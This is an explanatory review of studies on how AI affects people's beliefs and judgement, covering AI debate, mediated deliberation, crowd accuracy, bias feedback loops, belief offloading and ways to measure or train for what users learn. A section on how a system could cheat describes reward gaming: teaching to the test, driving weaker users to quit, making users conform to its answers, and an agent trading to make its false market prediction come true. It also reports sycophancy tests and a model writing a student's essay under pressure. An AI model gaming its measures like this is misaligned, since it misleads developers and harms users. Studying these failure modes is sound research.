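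People may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That works well as long as people know things the model doesn't, so the benefit should shrink as models learn more. The evidence is only suggestive, because hard questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. On reading-comprehension questions, where people also did better with the model, conversation length made no clear difference.

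### The 2026 debate experiment

Carro and colleagues tested debate with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. They balanced each group so that roughly half started with the right general belief, which for this question was that supersonic aircraft exist.

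Each participant chose between two statements and rated their confidence. They then read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Average confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
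| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 56 → 71 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs that took opposite sides | 50.5% | 57.1% | 63 → 76 |

Only the debate group's gain (second row) was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and it is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. With only 92 and 80 people in the groups, the debate group's final score is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, or than the consultancy group's final score. The study also had no control group that answered twice without hearing from an AI.

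It is fairer to look separately at people who started out right and people who started out wrong. Among those who were wrong, 35% changed to the right answer after a debate and 41% after consultancy. Among those who were right, only 11% changed to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 44% after consultancy. Debate therefore led far fewer people to abandon a right answer, but it didn't correct more mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found much the same, with clear differences in how often people gave up right answers but not in how often they corrected wrong ones.

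The third row shows accuracy on related claims that the debate didn't cover, to test whether the benefit spreads. Carro and colleagues think it does, because accuracy was about the same on these claims as on the debated ones. But the 58.4% accuracy on related claims could also be due to chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Even a clear gain wouldn't show that people had become better at judging new cases in general, because someone who learned from one debate that supersonic airliners used to fly could use that fact to answer another question about them.

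Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, but confidence rose from 66 to 71. Combining people's separate answers looked more promising. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority answer, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident answers raised the final figure to 65.3%. The researchers calculated these group results from existing answers, and no group actually voted.

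Carro and colleagues also used eight AI models as judges, and most did not benefit from debate. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but it fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.068) and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. After the debates, the larger models were still far more accurate than people, because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Someone who simply asked Claude Sonnet 4 would have been right about 85% of the time, much more often than the people who read debates between copies of a stronger model.

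As in Recchia and colleagues' first study, deferring to an AI would have worked better than judging its arguments. Debate can still be useful, because it is meant to help people when they don't know whether they can trust the AI. A stronger test would compare debate with an AI that chooses its own side, and report results separately for cases where that AI is wrong. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with a method like debate than with a leading model that chose its own side.

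### An AI that mediates

An AI mediator helps a group find common ground without arguing for an answer. The best-known one is the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public deliberation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants who discussed social and political issues. People wrote their opinions, one language model drafted statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted which drafts people would endorse. The group then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

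Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues also report that groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, but not after merely sharing their opinions. However, the system is designed to produce statements that people will endorse, and a group can endorse a statement that rests on a false claim. These results don't show that people knew more about the issues afterwards.

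Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. A system designed to produce consensus might obscure a disagreement that people needed to examine.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two later studies, with 204 and 675 participants, in which groups of three divided a donation between charities. People consistently preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mainly because they found them more inclusive, but the AI did not significantly increase agreement or make participation more equal.

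Opinions can also converge without any sign that they have improved. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people prepared for a group discussion in one of three ways. The gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank most when people had prepared with an AI, although opinions moved in a similar overall direction in all three conditions. The researchers say they do not treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself.

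Researchers need a task with a right answer to test whether mediation makes groups more accurate. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a *hidden profile*, a problem that a group can solve only by combining what its members know. In the study, 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a faculty job, and each group was randomly assigned to work with or without help from GPT-5. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, all three members saw the same four ratings, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate.

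GPT-5 could not see the ratings. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and raised objections when a group seemed to be agreeing too early. It did this either in the group chat or in private messages to each member.

| | All three chose the best candidate | Private ratings of the best candidate shared (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32.6% | 1.7 |
| AI in private messages | 56.5% | 1.9 |
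| AI in the group chat | 56.5% | 2.3 |

This is good evidence that an AI that doesn't know the answer can help a group reach the right decision. But part of the gain may come from the scoring. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with an AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. If two members had already found the best candidate and the AI only helped them win over the third, the group's score would go from wrong to right even though only one person changed their mind. Counting individual votes would show how much this matters.

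It is also unclear how the AI helped. Only the groups with the AI in their chat shared significantly more private information than groups without it, yet groups with private messages did just as well. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups with an AI facilitator shared about three more facts than groups with no facilitator (d = 0.61). But according to Córdova and colleagues, sharing more facts did not reliably lead to better decisions. To decide better, people also have to notice what the new facts imply.

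Córdova and colleagues measured how accurate groups were with the AI's help, but did not test any group later without it. They warn that groups could come to depend on such help and get worse at organising their own discussions.

### What if there is no right answer?

Unlike hiring exercises and facts about aircraft, many questions people deliberate about have no right answer, or at least none that researchers can look up. Suppose Dana wants her city to ban cars from the centre and Omar doesn't. After an hour with an AI mediator, they agree to close the centre to cars on Saturdays. Whether their judgments have improved depends on what counts as improvement.

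They may base their views on more accurate factual beliefs. Omar may have thought shops would lose half their customers, and Dana that the ban would eliminate the city's air pollution. Researchers could test such beliefs before and after the discussion, as Rahman and colleagues did with beliefs about masks. They would need a comparison group that read the same facts without discussing them, because people might learn as much from a leaflet. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that an AI could be an "expert on tap", finding sources and helping participants challenge each other's factual claims.

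Among the deliberation trials, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* and Córdova and colleagues' study came closest to measuring the accuracy of people's beliefs. The first counted the facts that groups shared, and the second scored the groups' decisions. The researchers supplied the relevant facts in both, so the results don't show whether discussing a real policy would give people more accurate beliefs about traffic or trade. The debate experiments measured factual beliefs directly, but their participants were judging claims rather than working out a policy together.

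Dana and Omar may instead have more considered views. Researchers could check whether they give the same answers a month later or whether each can explain the other's position fairly, though people can pass either test without having thought much about the issue. Researchers could also reword the question. If Omar supports the Saturday closure when the question mentions clean air but opposes it when the question mentions parking, he probably hasn't thought it through.

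Dana and Omar may also agree on all the facts, understand each other perfectly and still disagree about how much quiet streets are worth compared with easy parking. Researchers then have no answer key, even if there is a moral truth about the matter. Carro and colleagues used factual questions because a shift in opinion on a subjective question would not necessarily mean better judgment. The Saturday closure may still be a fair compromise that both can accept, but that is a different benefit from greater accuracy.

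## What happens to the beliefs of a whole population?

A group's combined judgment is often more accurate than its members' individual judgments, because one person's mistake can cancel out another's. If an AI leads everyone to make the same mistake, that benefit disappears. The group's combined judgment can therefore become less accurate even if its members' individual judgments become more accurate.

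### When everyone asks the same AI

Suppose Dana, Omar and Mei each guess the turnout at an election, which was 65%. Alone, they guess 40%, 60% and 80%. Then they all consult an AI, which estimates 56%, and they change their guesses to 55%, 56% and 57%.

| | Average estimate | Squared error of the average | Average squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 25 | 292 | 267 |
| After consulting the AI | 56 | 81 | 82 | 1 |

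In each row, the last three numbers fit an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

This follows because each person's error is the group's error plus that person's distance from the group average. Squaring and averaging these errors gives the group's squared error plus the variance, since the distances sum to zero and the cross term vanishes.

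The AI cut the average individual error by about 72%, but it also removed nearly all the variance among the guesses, so the group's squared error more than tripled. Dana's low guess had offset Mei's high one, but with the AI all three guesses are too low.

Omar's estimate got worse, going from 5 points off to 9. But a group's average can become less accurate even if every member's estimate improves. Suppose the group were only Dana and Mei, and they had first said 50 and 80. Their average of 65 would have been exactly right. Moving to 55 and 57 would bring both closer to the truth but leave their average 9 points too low.

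If everyone adopts an AI's answer, the group's error equals the AI's error. The group becomes less accurate if the AI's answer is further from the truth than the average of the group's original answers, even if the AI is more accurate than almost everyone in the group. An AI answer of 64 would have made both the individuals and the group more accurate.

The identity doesn't imply that groups should disagree as much as possible, because a change in the spread of estimates usually changes the individual errors too, as Nobre and Fontanari (2020) explain in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*. If Dana had said 10 instead of 40, the variance would have risen to 867, and the group's squared error would also have risen, from 25 to 225.

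Nobre and Fontanari also asked 105 students to guess the number of candies in a jar. The average guess was 531 and the true number was 636. When they drew thousands of random groups from these guesses, the spread of guesses within a group was almost unrelated to the accuracy of its average. Larger groups didn't correct the underestimate. The average of a group of five had a 14% chance of being within 5% of the true number, but for large groups this chance fell towards zero because their averages settled closer to 531.

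Groups benefit when people make different mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not just a wide spread of answers. People and AI may complement each other in this way. Carro and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed groups of either kind alone. The people were individually less accurate than the models but more varied.

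### Have AI errors reached human forecasts?

The turnout example describes a real population only if AI models make similar mistakes and people adopt those mistakes. Spiro tested both conditions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, using questions from Metaculus.

Spiro first gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, and concludes that asking all three models is barely better than asking one.

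That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because on yes-or-no questions the shared outcome alone makes errors correlate. If half the events happen, two people who pick random numbers between 40% and 60% will have errors that correlate at about 0.99, although their forecasts are unrelated. A fairer benchmark would be the correlation between individual human forecasters' errors on the same questions.

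The second test looked for the models' influence on people. Spiro found 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each one, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The crowd did tend to move towards the models' forecasts, but news could have moved it that way without anyone asking an AI. He therefore separated the two influences:

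change in crowd forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The b term measures movement towards the truth, and c measures any additional movement towards the models' forecasts. The estimate of c was 0.023 (p = 0.36). At that value, if the crowd's forecast was 40% and the models' was 60%, the crowd would have moved about half a percentage point towards the models beyond what the outcome explains. The 95% confidence interval for this movement runs from half a point away from the models to one and a half points towards them.

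The test found no clear sign that AI errors had reached the crowd, but it could easily have missed a small effect. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance, but his standard error implies that about 1,300 are needed.

The test is also limited because it covers only the first months of ChatGPT, and its model forecasts came from newer systems than the one people were using then. Metaculus reports a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and that median would barely move if only a minority of forecasters copied an AI.

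Another reason for caution is that the participants, Metaculus forecasters, had little reason to defer to an AI. They keep track records, and their combined Brier score on the 568 questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot about an election has no track record to protect and may not know when to doubt the answer. Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, which recruited people online, also found no consistent loss of crowd accuracy, but it had only six questions.

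Spiro's last test compared the direction of people's and models' errors across five topics. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already similar (r = 0.87, p = 0.053). For example, people and models both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. If so, an AI would often confirm a mistake people already make rather than introduce a new one. With only five topics, this evidence is only suggestive.

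### Feedback loops

AI that learns people's biases may pass them on to other people. Glickman and Sharot tested this in the laboratory in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a small image classifier on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time.

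The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the faces don't predict which answer people will give, a system can still be right slightly more than half the time by always choosing the more common answer. In a check with random labels, 53% of them "sad", the classifier labeled every array sad. When the labels were accurate apart from the same slight bias, it reproduced the bias without enlarging it.

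A new group of 50 people judged each array before seeing the classifier's answer. They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time in a baseline round without the classifier, 56.3% across all the trials with it, and 61.4% in the final block of those trials. Since they answered first, they had learned the bias and were applying it to new faces rather than copying the classifier's answers. A comparison group of 50 who saw other people's answers instead showed no clear change.

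The same kind of learning can also make people more accurate. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, again before seeing an algorithm's answer. After a baseline round, they worked with three algorithms in varying order: an accurate one, one that was about 25 points too high, and one with random errors. With the accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Practice may explain part of that, but their error was 14.4 points with the random-error algorithm, so the accurate answers probably taught them something. The biased algorithm raised their estimates by about two points from baseline, and people underestimated how much it had influenced them.

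A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a real image generator. When asked for financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. Before briefly viewing such images, 100 people chose white men as most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time. Afterward, they did so 38% of the time. People who viewed abstract patterns showed no similar rise.

These experiments show that AI can pass a bias from one group of people to another. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second AI on the newly biased people's responses, so the idea that the bias would grow with every round is an extrapolation. They also didn't test chatbots or measure whether the effects lasted.

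Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what repeated rounds could do. Suppose many people lean slightly towards a false claim. A chatbot learns the claim from them and repeats it, and each person treats the answer as independent evidence. They become more confident, and the chatbot learns from that too. In the model, beliefs settle on a wrong value if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

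Trust here is the weight one side gives to the other's stated certainty. With 100 people, a weight above a tenth on both sides is enough. But nobody in the model realises that they are counting their own views twice. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, or knowledge that an AI gains without people, could move beliefs back towards the truth.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in a year of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. Variety turned downward when each of three new model versions arrived, as they had predicted. Over the whole period, however, it fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after updates, but only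 two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and aren't sure why the drops occurred. The evidence also concerns what people wrote about, which can become less varied without their beliefs becoming less accurate.

### Handing beliefs over

People would spread an AI's mistakes most readily if they let it decide what they believe. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) calls this *belief offloading*, which means using an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief. The paper distinguishes it from delegating research. Dana delegates research if she asks a chatbot for the arguments about a car ban and then makes up her own mind, but she offloads the belief if she supports the ban mainly because the chatbot endorsed it.

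They set three conditions. She must hold the belief at least partly because of the AI's answer, she must reason from it or act on it, and it must go on guiding her later. They also propose three levels of consequences:

| Effects | In Dana's case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First-order: a single belief | She accepts the chatbot's view of the ban | Many experiments show AI changing individual beliefs |
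| Second-order: patterns of action or justification | She repeats its arguments to her friends | Limited, such as changes in what people say they would post |
| Third-order: beliefs that persist and spread | The view shapes her other opinions and shifts those of her group | Some for persistence and spread within one person, but not for spread through a population |

Guingrich and colleagues present no data of their own and describe the size and direction of these effects as open questions. The evidence in the table comes mostly from persuasion experiments like those on conspiracy theories, where effects lasted two months and extended to other beliefs. Those experiments don't establish offloading, because someone who changes their mind after weighing an AI's evidence has still done some of the thinking. The film questions come closer to showing it, because people gave up answers they could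 have found themselves, but nobody checked whether they still believed the AI's answers later.

How much people offload their beliefs to AI in everyday use is harder to study, and *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) also treats it as unknown. Guingrich and colleagues argue that a minority who offload their beliefs could influence many others, but they base this on research into how behaviour spreads between people, not on studies of AI.

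Offloading also doesn't necessarily make beliefs less accurate. If the AI is usually right, Dana may end up with more accurate beliefs but be less able to explain or defend them.

### What would a population study measure?

Researchers could find out whether AI is changing the accuracy of a population's beliefs by repeatedly asking large samples of people the same kinds of factual and forecasting questions and recording how much they use AI. They would need several measures, because any single one can be misleading.

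The first is *accuracy on resolved questions*, both for individuals and for their combined answer. In the turnout example, a survey that reported only individual accuracy would show a large improvement but not that the combined answer became less accurate.

*Error correlation* would help explain such a loss. If N people are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at r, their average is as reliable as that of

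N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

people with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand people are worth about five independent ones. If AI raised it to 0.4, they would be worth two and a half. Questions with numerical answers suit this measure better than yes-or-no forecasts, where the shared outcome inflates the correlation.

The *range of views* shows whether people are converging, but not whether that is good. It would shrink if everyone learned the correct turnout figure or if everyone adopted the same wrong one. On questions of value, where researchers have no correct answers to compare against, it may be all they can measure.

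Researchers would also have to compare regions or periods with different levels of AI use. Regions that adopt AI early may be richer or better educated, so comparing changes in regions' accuracy is more useful than comparing their levels of accuracy. Comparing periods has a similar problem, since an election or a war can change beliefs in the same month that a new model is released. Qiu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by looking for abrupt changes on the dates when one model replaced another.

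A randomised study would be more convincing, and Qiu and colleagues suggest running one with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for some users. But people talk to each other, so a false belief could pass from the AI group to the control group and hide the effect. Randomising whole towns or workplaces would reduce this problem and would also let researchers see whether beliefs spread to people who never used the AI.

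Researchers may not have long to make some of these comparisons. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether it is still possible to sample human behaviour that AI has not influenced. Even people who avoid chatbots read articles and hear opinions that AI helped to shape. Surveys from before ChatGPT would provide a cleaner baseline, but only for questions that researchers asked then.

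### What 30 researchers expect

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., June 2026) argues that AI threatens humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Several of its 30 authors ran persuasion experiments that supply much of the evidence on AI and belief. The paper describes three mechanisms, some better supported than others.

| Mechanism | What studies have found | What remains a forecast |
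|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | AI can move people towards false claims as well as true ones | That this will cause a decline across society |
| Cognitive offloading | Some people do worse without AI after using it, while others do no worse or improve | Widespread cognitive decline |
| Feedback loops | People can learn an AI's bias, and there are mixed signs that users' ideas are becoming less varied | Societies splitting into groups with separate pictures of the world |

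Yang and colleagues write that feedback loops already make ideas more alike and may later cause fragmentation. Evidence from forecasting and chatbot conversations does not fully support the first claim, at least if it covers beliefs about facts. Spiro found no clear influence on forecasts, and Qiu and colleagues found that variety increased in some of their data.

If everyone relied on similar chatbots, surveys should show a narrowing range of views. If each person's chatbot adapted to what that person already believed, views could stay far apart while everyone became more certain. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. A study would therefore need to track people's confidence and their response to new evidence as well as the range of their views.

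The most serious forecast is that the three mechanisms will amplify one another. For example, people who stop checking claims may be easier to persuade, and a chatbot may then learn from what they write. Each step is plausible, but the experiments have mostly studied one mechanism at a time, so they can't show how strongly one increases another.

Yang and colleagues also think AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how people reason, though not by default. The dot experiment is a small example of both possibilities. People learned from both the accurate algorithm and the biased one, but were less aware of what they had learned from the biased one.

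## Should AI systems be judged by what their users come to know?

If AI could improve how people reason but won't do so by default, developers have to decide what to aim for. They could aim to improve how accurate people are without the AI, which many of the studies so far have measured. But we judge other tools, such as maps, by how well people do while using them.

### The case for deferring

Suppose Dana judges 60% of headlines correctly on her own, a chatbot judges 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42% of all headlines, with only the chatbot right on 36% and only Dana right on 6%. When they disagree, the chatbot is right six times out of seven. Unless Dana can tell when the chatbot is wrong, following her own judgment over the chatbot's will make her less accurate on average, and learning to do better would take time she could spend on something else.

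*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out a philosophical version of this argument, called AI Preemptionism. On this view, when an AI is a recognised authority on a subject, its output should replace the user's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Some specialised systems don't get tired, lack certain human biases, and can improve much faster than human experts.

There are at least three replies, and each works better for some tasks than for others.

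Someone has to notice the AI's errors, which is a good reason to have some skilled checkers but not to make every user one. A few engineers can check arithmetic, or code that comes with good tests, on everyone's behalf. Checking for others is harder when the error depends on something only the user knows, such as what a patient said during an examination. But the argument for human checking weakens as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that people could add almost nothing to GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments of the factual statements in their study. People also often catch fewer errors once they have seen an AI's advice, so keeping them involved doesn't guarantee that they will catch any.

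Someone also has to choose the AI's goals, because knowing the best way to reach a goal doesn't settle whether to pursue it. This reply is strongest for choices about jobs, medical treatment or votes, where the best answer depends on what a person values, and it hardly applies to tasks like converting euros into dollars. Even where it applies, people need to understand their options well enough to choose between them, but they may not need to work out every fact themselves.

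Finally, people may have to cope when the AI is unavailable or compromised. Losing access matters most to people who must act at once, as a surgeon or pilot might. If Dana's chatbot goes down while she is reading the news, she can wait. A compromised AI is more dangerous to her because she may not know anything is wrong. Marchal and colleagues warn that attackers can plant misleading material in the databases that AI systems search. This is a serious worry for elections and financial advice, and less of one for recipes, because many people have a motive to mislead others about votes and money.

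Sometimes the user's own skill is also a goal. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), which proposes a way for AI to assist people without eroding their abilities, gives performance driving, surgical training and rehabilitation as examples.

These considerations suggest a rough way to weigh the two kinds of accuracy:

value = (1 − λ) × assisted accuracy + λ × unassisted accuracy

Here λ is the share of cases that people will have to judge alone, with important cases counting for more. Suppose people who use one chatbot are 82% accurate with its help and 61% accurate alone, while people who use another, which teaches more, are 76% accurate with its help and 70% accurate alone. The second chatbot is better only if λ is above 0.4. The weight λ is close to zero for someone converting currency and close to one for a student who will sit an exam. A general chatbot has both kinds of user, so no single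 weight will suit them all.

### Three things a developer could measure

| Measure | When the result arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's behaviour in simulated chats | Before release | No real person learns anything |
| Users' ratings | Right after a conversation | People often misjudge what they have learned |
| Users' later unassisted accuracy | Weeks or months later | Slow, expensive and noisy |

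The largest attempt at the first is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026), which tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the tested model had shown a particular behaviour. Some of the 809 behaviours were helpful, such as guiding a student's reasoning, and others were harmful, such as doing the student's work without any teaching.

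The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas but wrote the whole essay under pressure.

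These figures don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to push the models into failing. The researchers also tested the models without the learning modes that some products offer. When human experts reviewed a sample of conversations for four of the behaviours, they disagreed most about whether a model had supported the user's learning.

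Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that ImpactBench measures "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves". A model could therefore pass every test of good teaching without its users learning more. For example, the benchmark gives higher scores to models that make users do some of the work. This often helps, but it didn't help the students in Berlin who had to read before they could use their AI tutor. Researchers could check the benchmark by randomly assigning people to models with very different scores and later testing the people without AI.

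Ratings at least come from real people, and developers already rely on them heavily. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on immediate satisfaction neglects longer-term effects, including effects on people's cognitive abilities. Experiments can test whether satisfaction and learning diverge, and one measured both in the same people.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 628 US adults who tried to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. A simulated AI recommended an exercise and was right 71.4% of the time. GPT-4 wrote the explanations. Ordinary explanations listed reasons for the recommendation, while *contrastive* ones compared it with what most people would choose. For Natalie, who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility,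 the contrastive explanation was that many people would pick resistance training but pilates would do more for her flexibility.

Everyone then answered five more questions without AI. After adjustment for a pre-test, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% for ordinary explanations (p = 0.02) and 32% for no AI. The two kinds of explanation had led to similar accuracy while people had the AI. The comparison with no AI probably overstates the benefit of AI, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% during practice from the AI groups but not from the group without AI. That rule applied equally to both kinds of explanation, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them. But the test came straight after practice, so the gain may not have lasted.

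Among people who had the AI, those who learned more did not feel more competent, and they enjoyed the task very slightly less (r = −0.09). Those who followed more of its wrong recommendations trusted it more and felt more connected to it (r = 0.22). The correlations are small, but a developer who trained an AI on ratings like these would, if anything, favor an AI whose users learn less and follow more of its wrong recommendations.

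### Testing whether the AI deserves trust

If many people will defer to AI whatever anyone advises, it makes sense to test whether the AI deserves their deference. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "epistemic virtue evals" for this purpose. In a *flip test*, researchers give a model two versions of a question that differ only in whose side the answer favours. For example, they might ask whether a business plan is sound, first presenting it as the user's own and then as a rival's. A model that rates the plan higher when it is presented as the user's is sycophantic. The same method can reveal a bias towards the company that made the model.

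Other tests would score the model's stated probabilities with proper scoring rules and penalise hedging that obscures its position. In "pedantic mode", a model would have to avoid any statement that a careful reader could take to mean something false. This is stricter than ordinary fact-checking, although a model could still mislead people by leaving things out. Forethought suggests changing the tests from time to time so that developers don't just train models to pass them.

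Marchal and colleagues also want AI systems to earn trust, partly by explaining what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. But they go further towards measuring effects on people. They suggest scoring whether a model respectfully challenges false assumptions in a user's question. Before release, developers could test, for instance, whether a simulated social network of AI agents detects and corrects an attempt to erase evidence of a historical event. They also propose following real users over time, though they warn that a loss of skill could take years to appear and that the technology may have changed by then.

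They acknowledge that someone who asks a quick question may find an AI that encourages reflection unhelpful or pedantic. Their example of a better approach is an AI that, if the user wishes, asks what the user thinks of an essay's structure instead of offering to write the essay.

### Training an AI on what people learn

A developer who measures users' later accuracy could also train an AI to increase it. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The reward could be the weighted sum above, which combines whether the user gets the current question right with whether they later get a related one right without the AI.

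The second part arrives late. If Dana does well on a test in December, it is hard to know which of her forty conversations in October helped. A thumbs-up, by contrast, arrives within seconds and applies to a particular reply. The second part is also noisy. If each person answers six true-or-false questions, someone with a 60% chance of getting each one right will typically score about 20 percentage points above or below 60% by luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions of a chatbot, a developer would need about 250 people per version, even if everyone had the same ability.

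One way to avoid the delay is to train the AI with simulated students. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutoring models this way, rewarding them for how much a simulated student learned. On one automated measure of teaching quality, the largest model scored higher than any other tutor tested. But the student was a language model that never changed, so a tutor could get good at correcting that model's particular mistakes without getting better at helping people. The tutors also weren't rewarded for being encouraging, which might matter a good deal to a struggling child.

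Another approach is to estimate skill continuously. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a coach that shares control of a physical task with the learner. The coach can't observe skill directly, so it updates an estimate as the learner practises, treating faster passages as a sign of greater skill. Speed would be a poor guide for Dana, who could get through headlines quickly by agreeing with the chatbot.

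### How a system could cheat

*Position* (2026) argues that rewards based on outcomes are harder to game than rewards based on approval. Flattery can win approval, but it can't change whether a forecast comes true. A system can still exploit the gap between an outcome and the way developers measure it, and that gap can be wide when the outcome is learning.

A system rewarded for users' scores on a later test could teach to the test. If the test repeats a question from the conversation, the system can earn the reward most quickly by telling people the answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* likewise found that whether such a reward favours teaching over telling depends on how developers measure learning.

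Even an honest choice of test can determine which system scores higher. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which 221 people made diagnostic decisions with either advice or feedback from an AI. On later cases with a "hidden criterion", which they judged alone, people who had received feedback were about 7.8 points more accurate than those who had received advice. The feedback group was less accurate on cases with a known criterion, and the two groups' overall accuracy was similar. A developer who tested only one kind of case would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

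A system could also score better by favouring users who are easy to help. Suppose half of a tutor's students would improve from 60% to 70%, and the other half from 40% to 45%, for an average gain of 7.5 points. If the tutor is so discouraging that the weaker half quit before the final test, the measured average gain rises to 10 points, although nobody has learned any more. To prevent this, developers would have to assign users at random and try to test even those who quit.

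The most worrying possibility is that a system makes people conform to its answers. Suppose it is right about 90% of claims and the developer uses its answers as the answer key. A user who believes everything it says scores 100%, while one who has caught all its mistakes scores 90%. An independent key would fix the scoring, but if the AI is usually right, agreeing with it would still look like learning. The test must therefore include claims the AI gets wrong, for the same reason that measuring a truth advantage requires false claims.

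A powerful enough system might even change the facts to fit its answers. Marchal and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that makes a false prediction about a market, then makes trades to make it come true.

Only some subjects have independent answer keys. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* contrasts forecasting, where events eventually settle the question, with conceptual research, where it is hard to tell a clarifying idea from one that is merely satisfying. If developers reward an AI for whatever people find helpful in subjects like conceptual research, they may have no good way to notice that it has become persuasive instead of accurate.

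### Choosing when to show advice

Researchers have made at least one serious attempt to train an AI on what real people learn. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used a similar exercise task and a reward of the form described above. The system chose whether to show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button to request advice, or nothing, but it didn't write the advice.

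The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received these kinds of help more or less at random. They then used a learning algorithm to work out when to show each kind. The algorithm produced separate schedules for people high and low in *need for cognition*, which is how inclined someone is to do demanding thinking when they don't have to.

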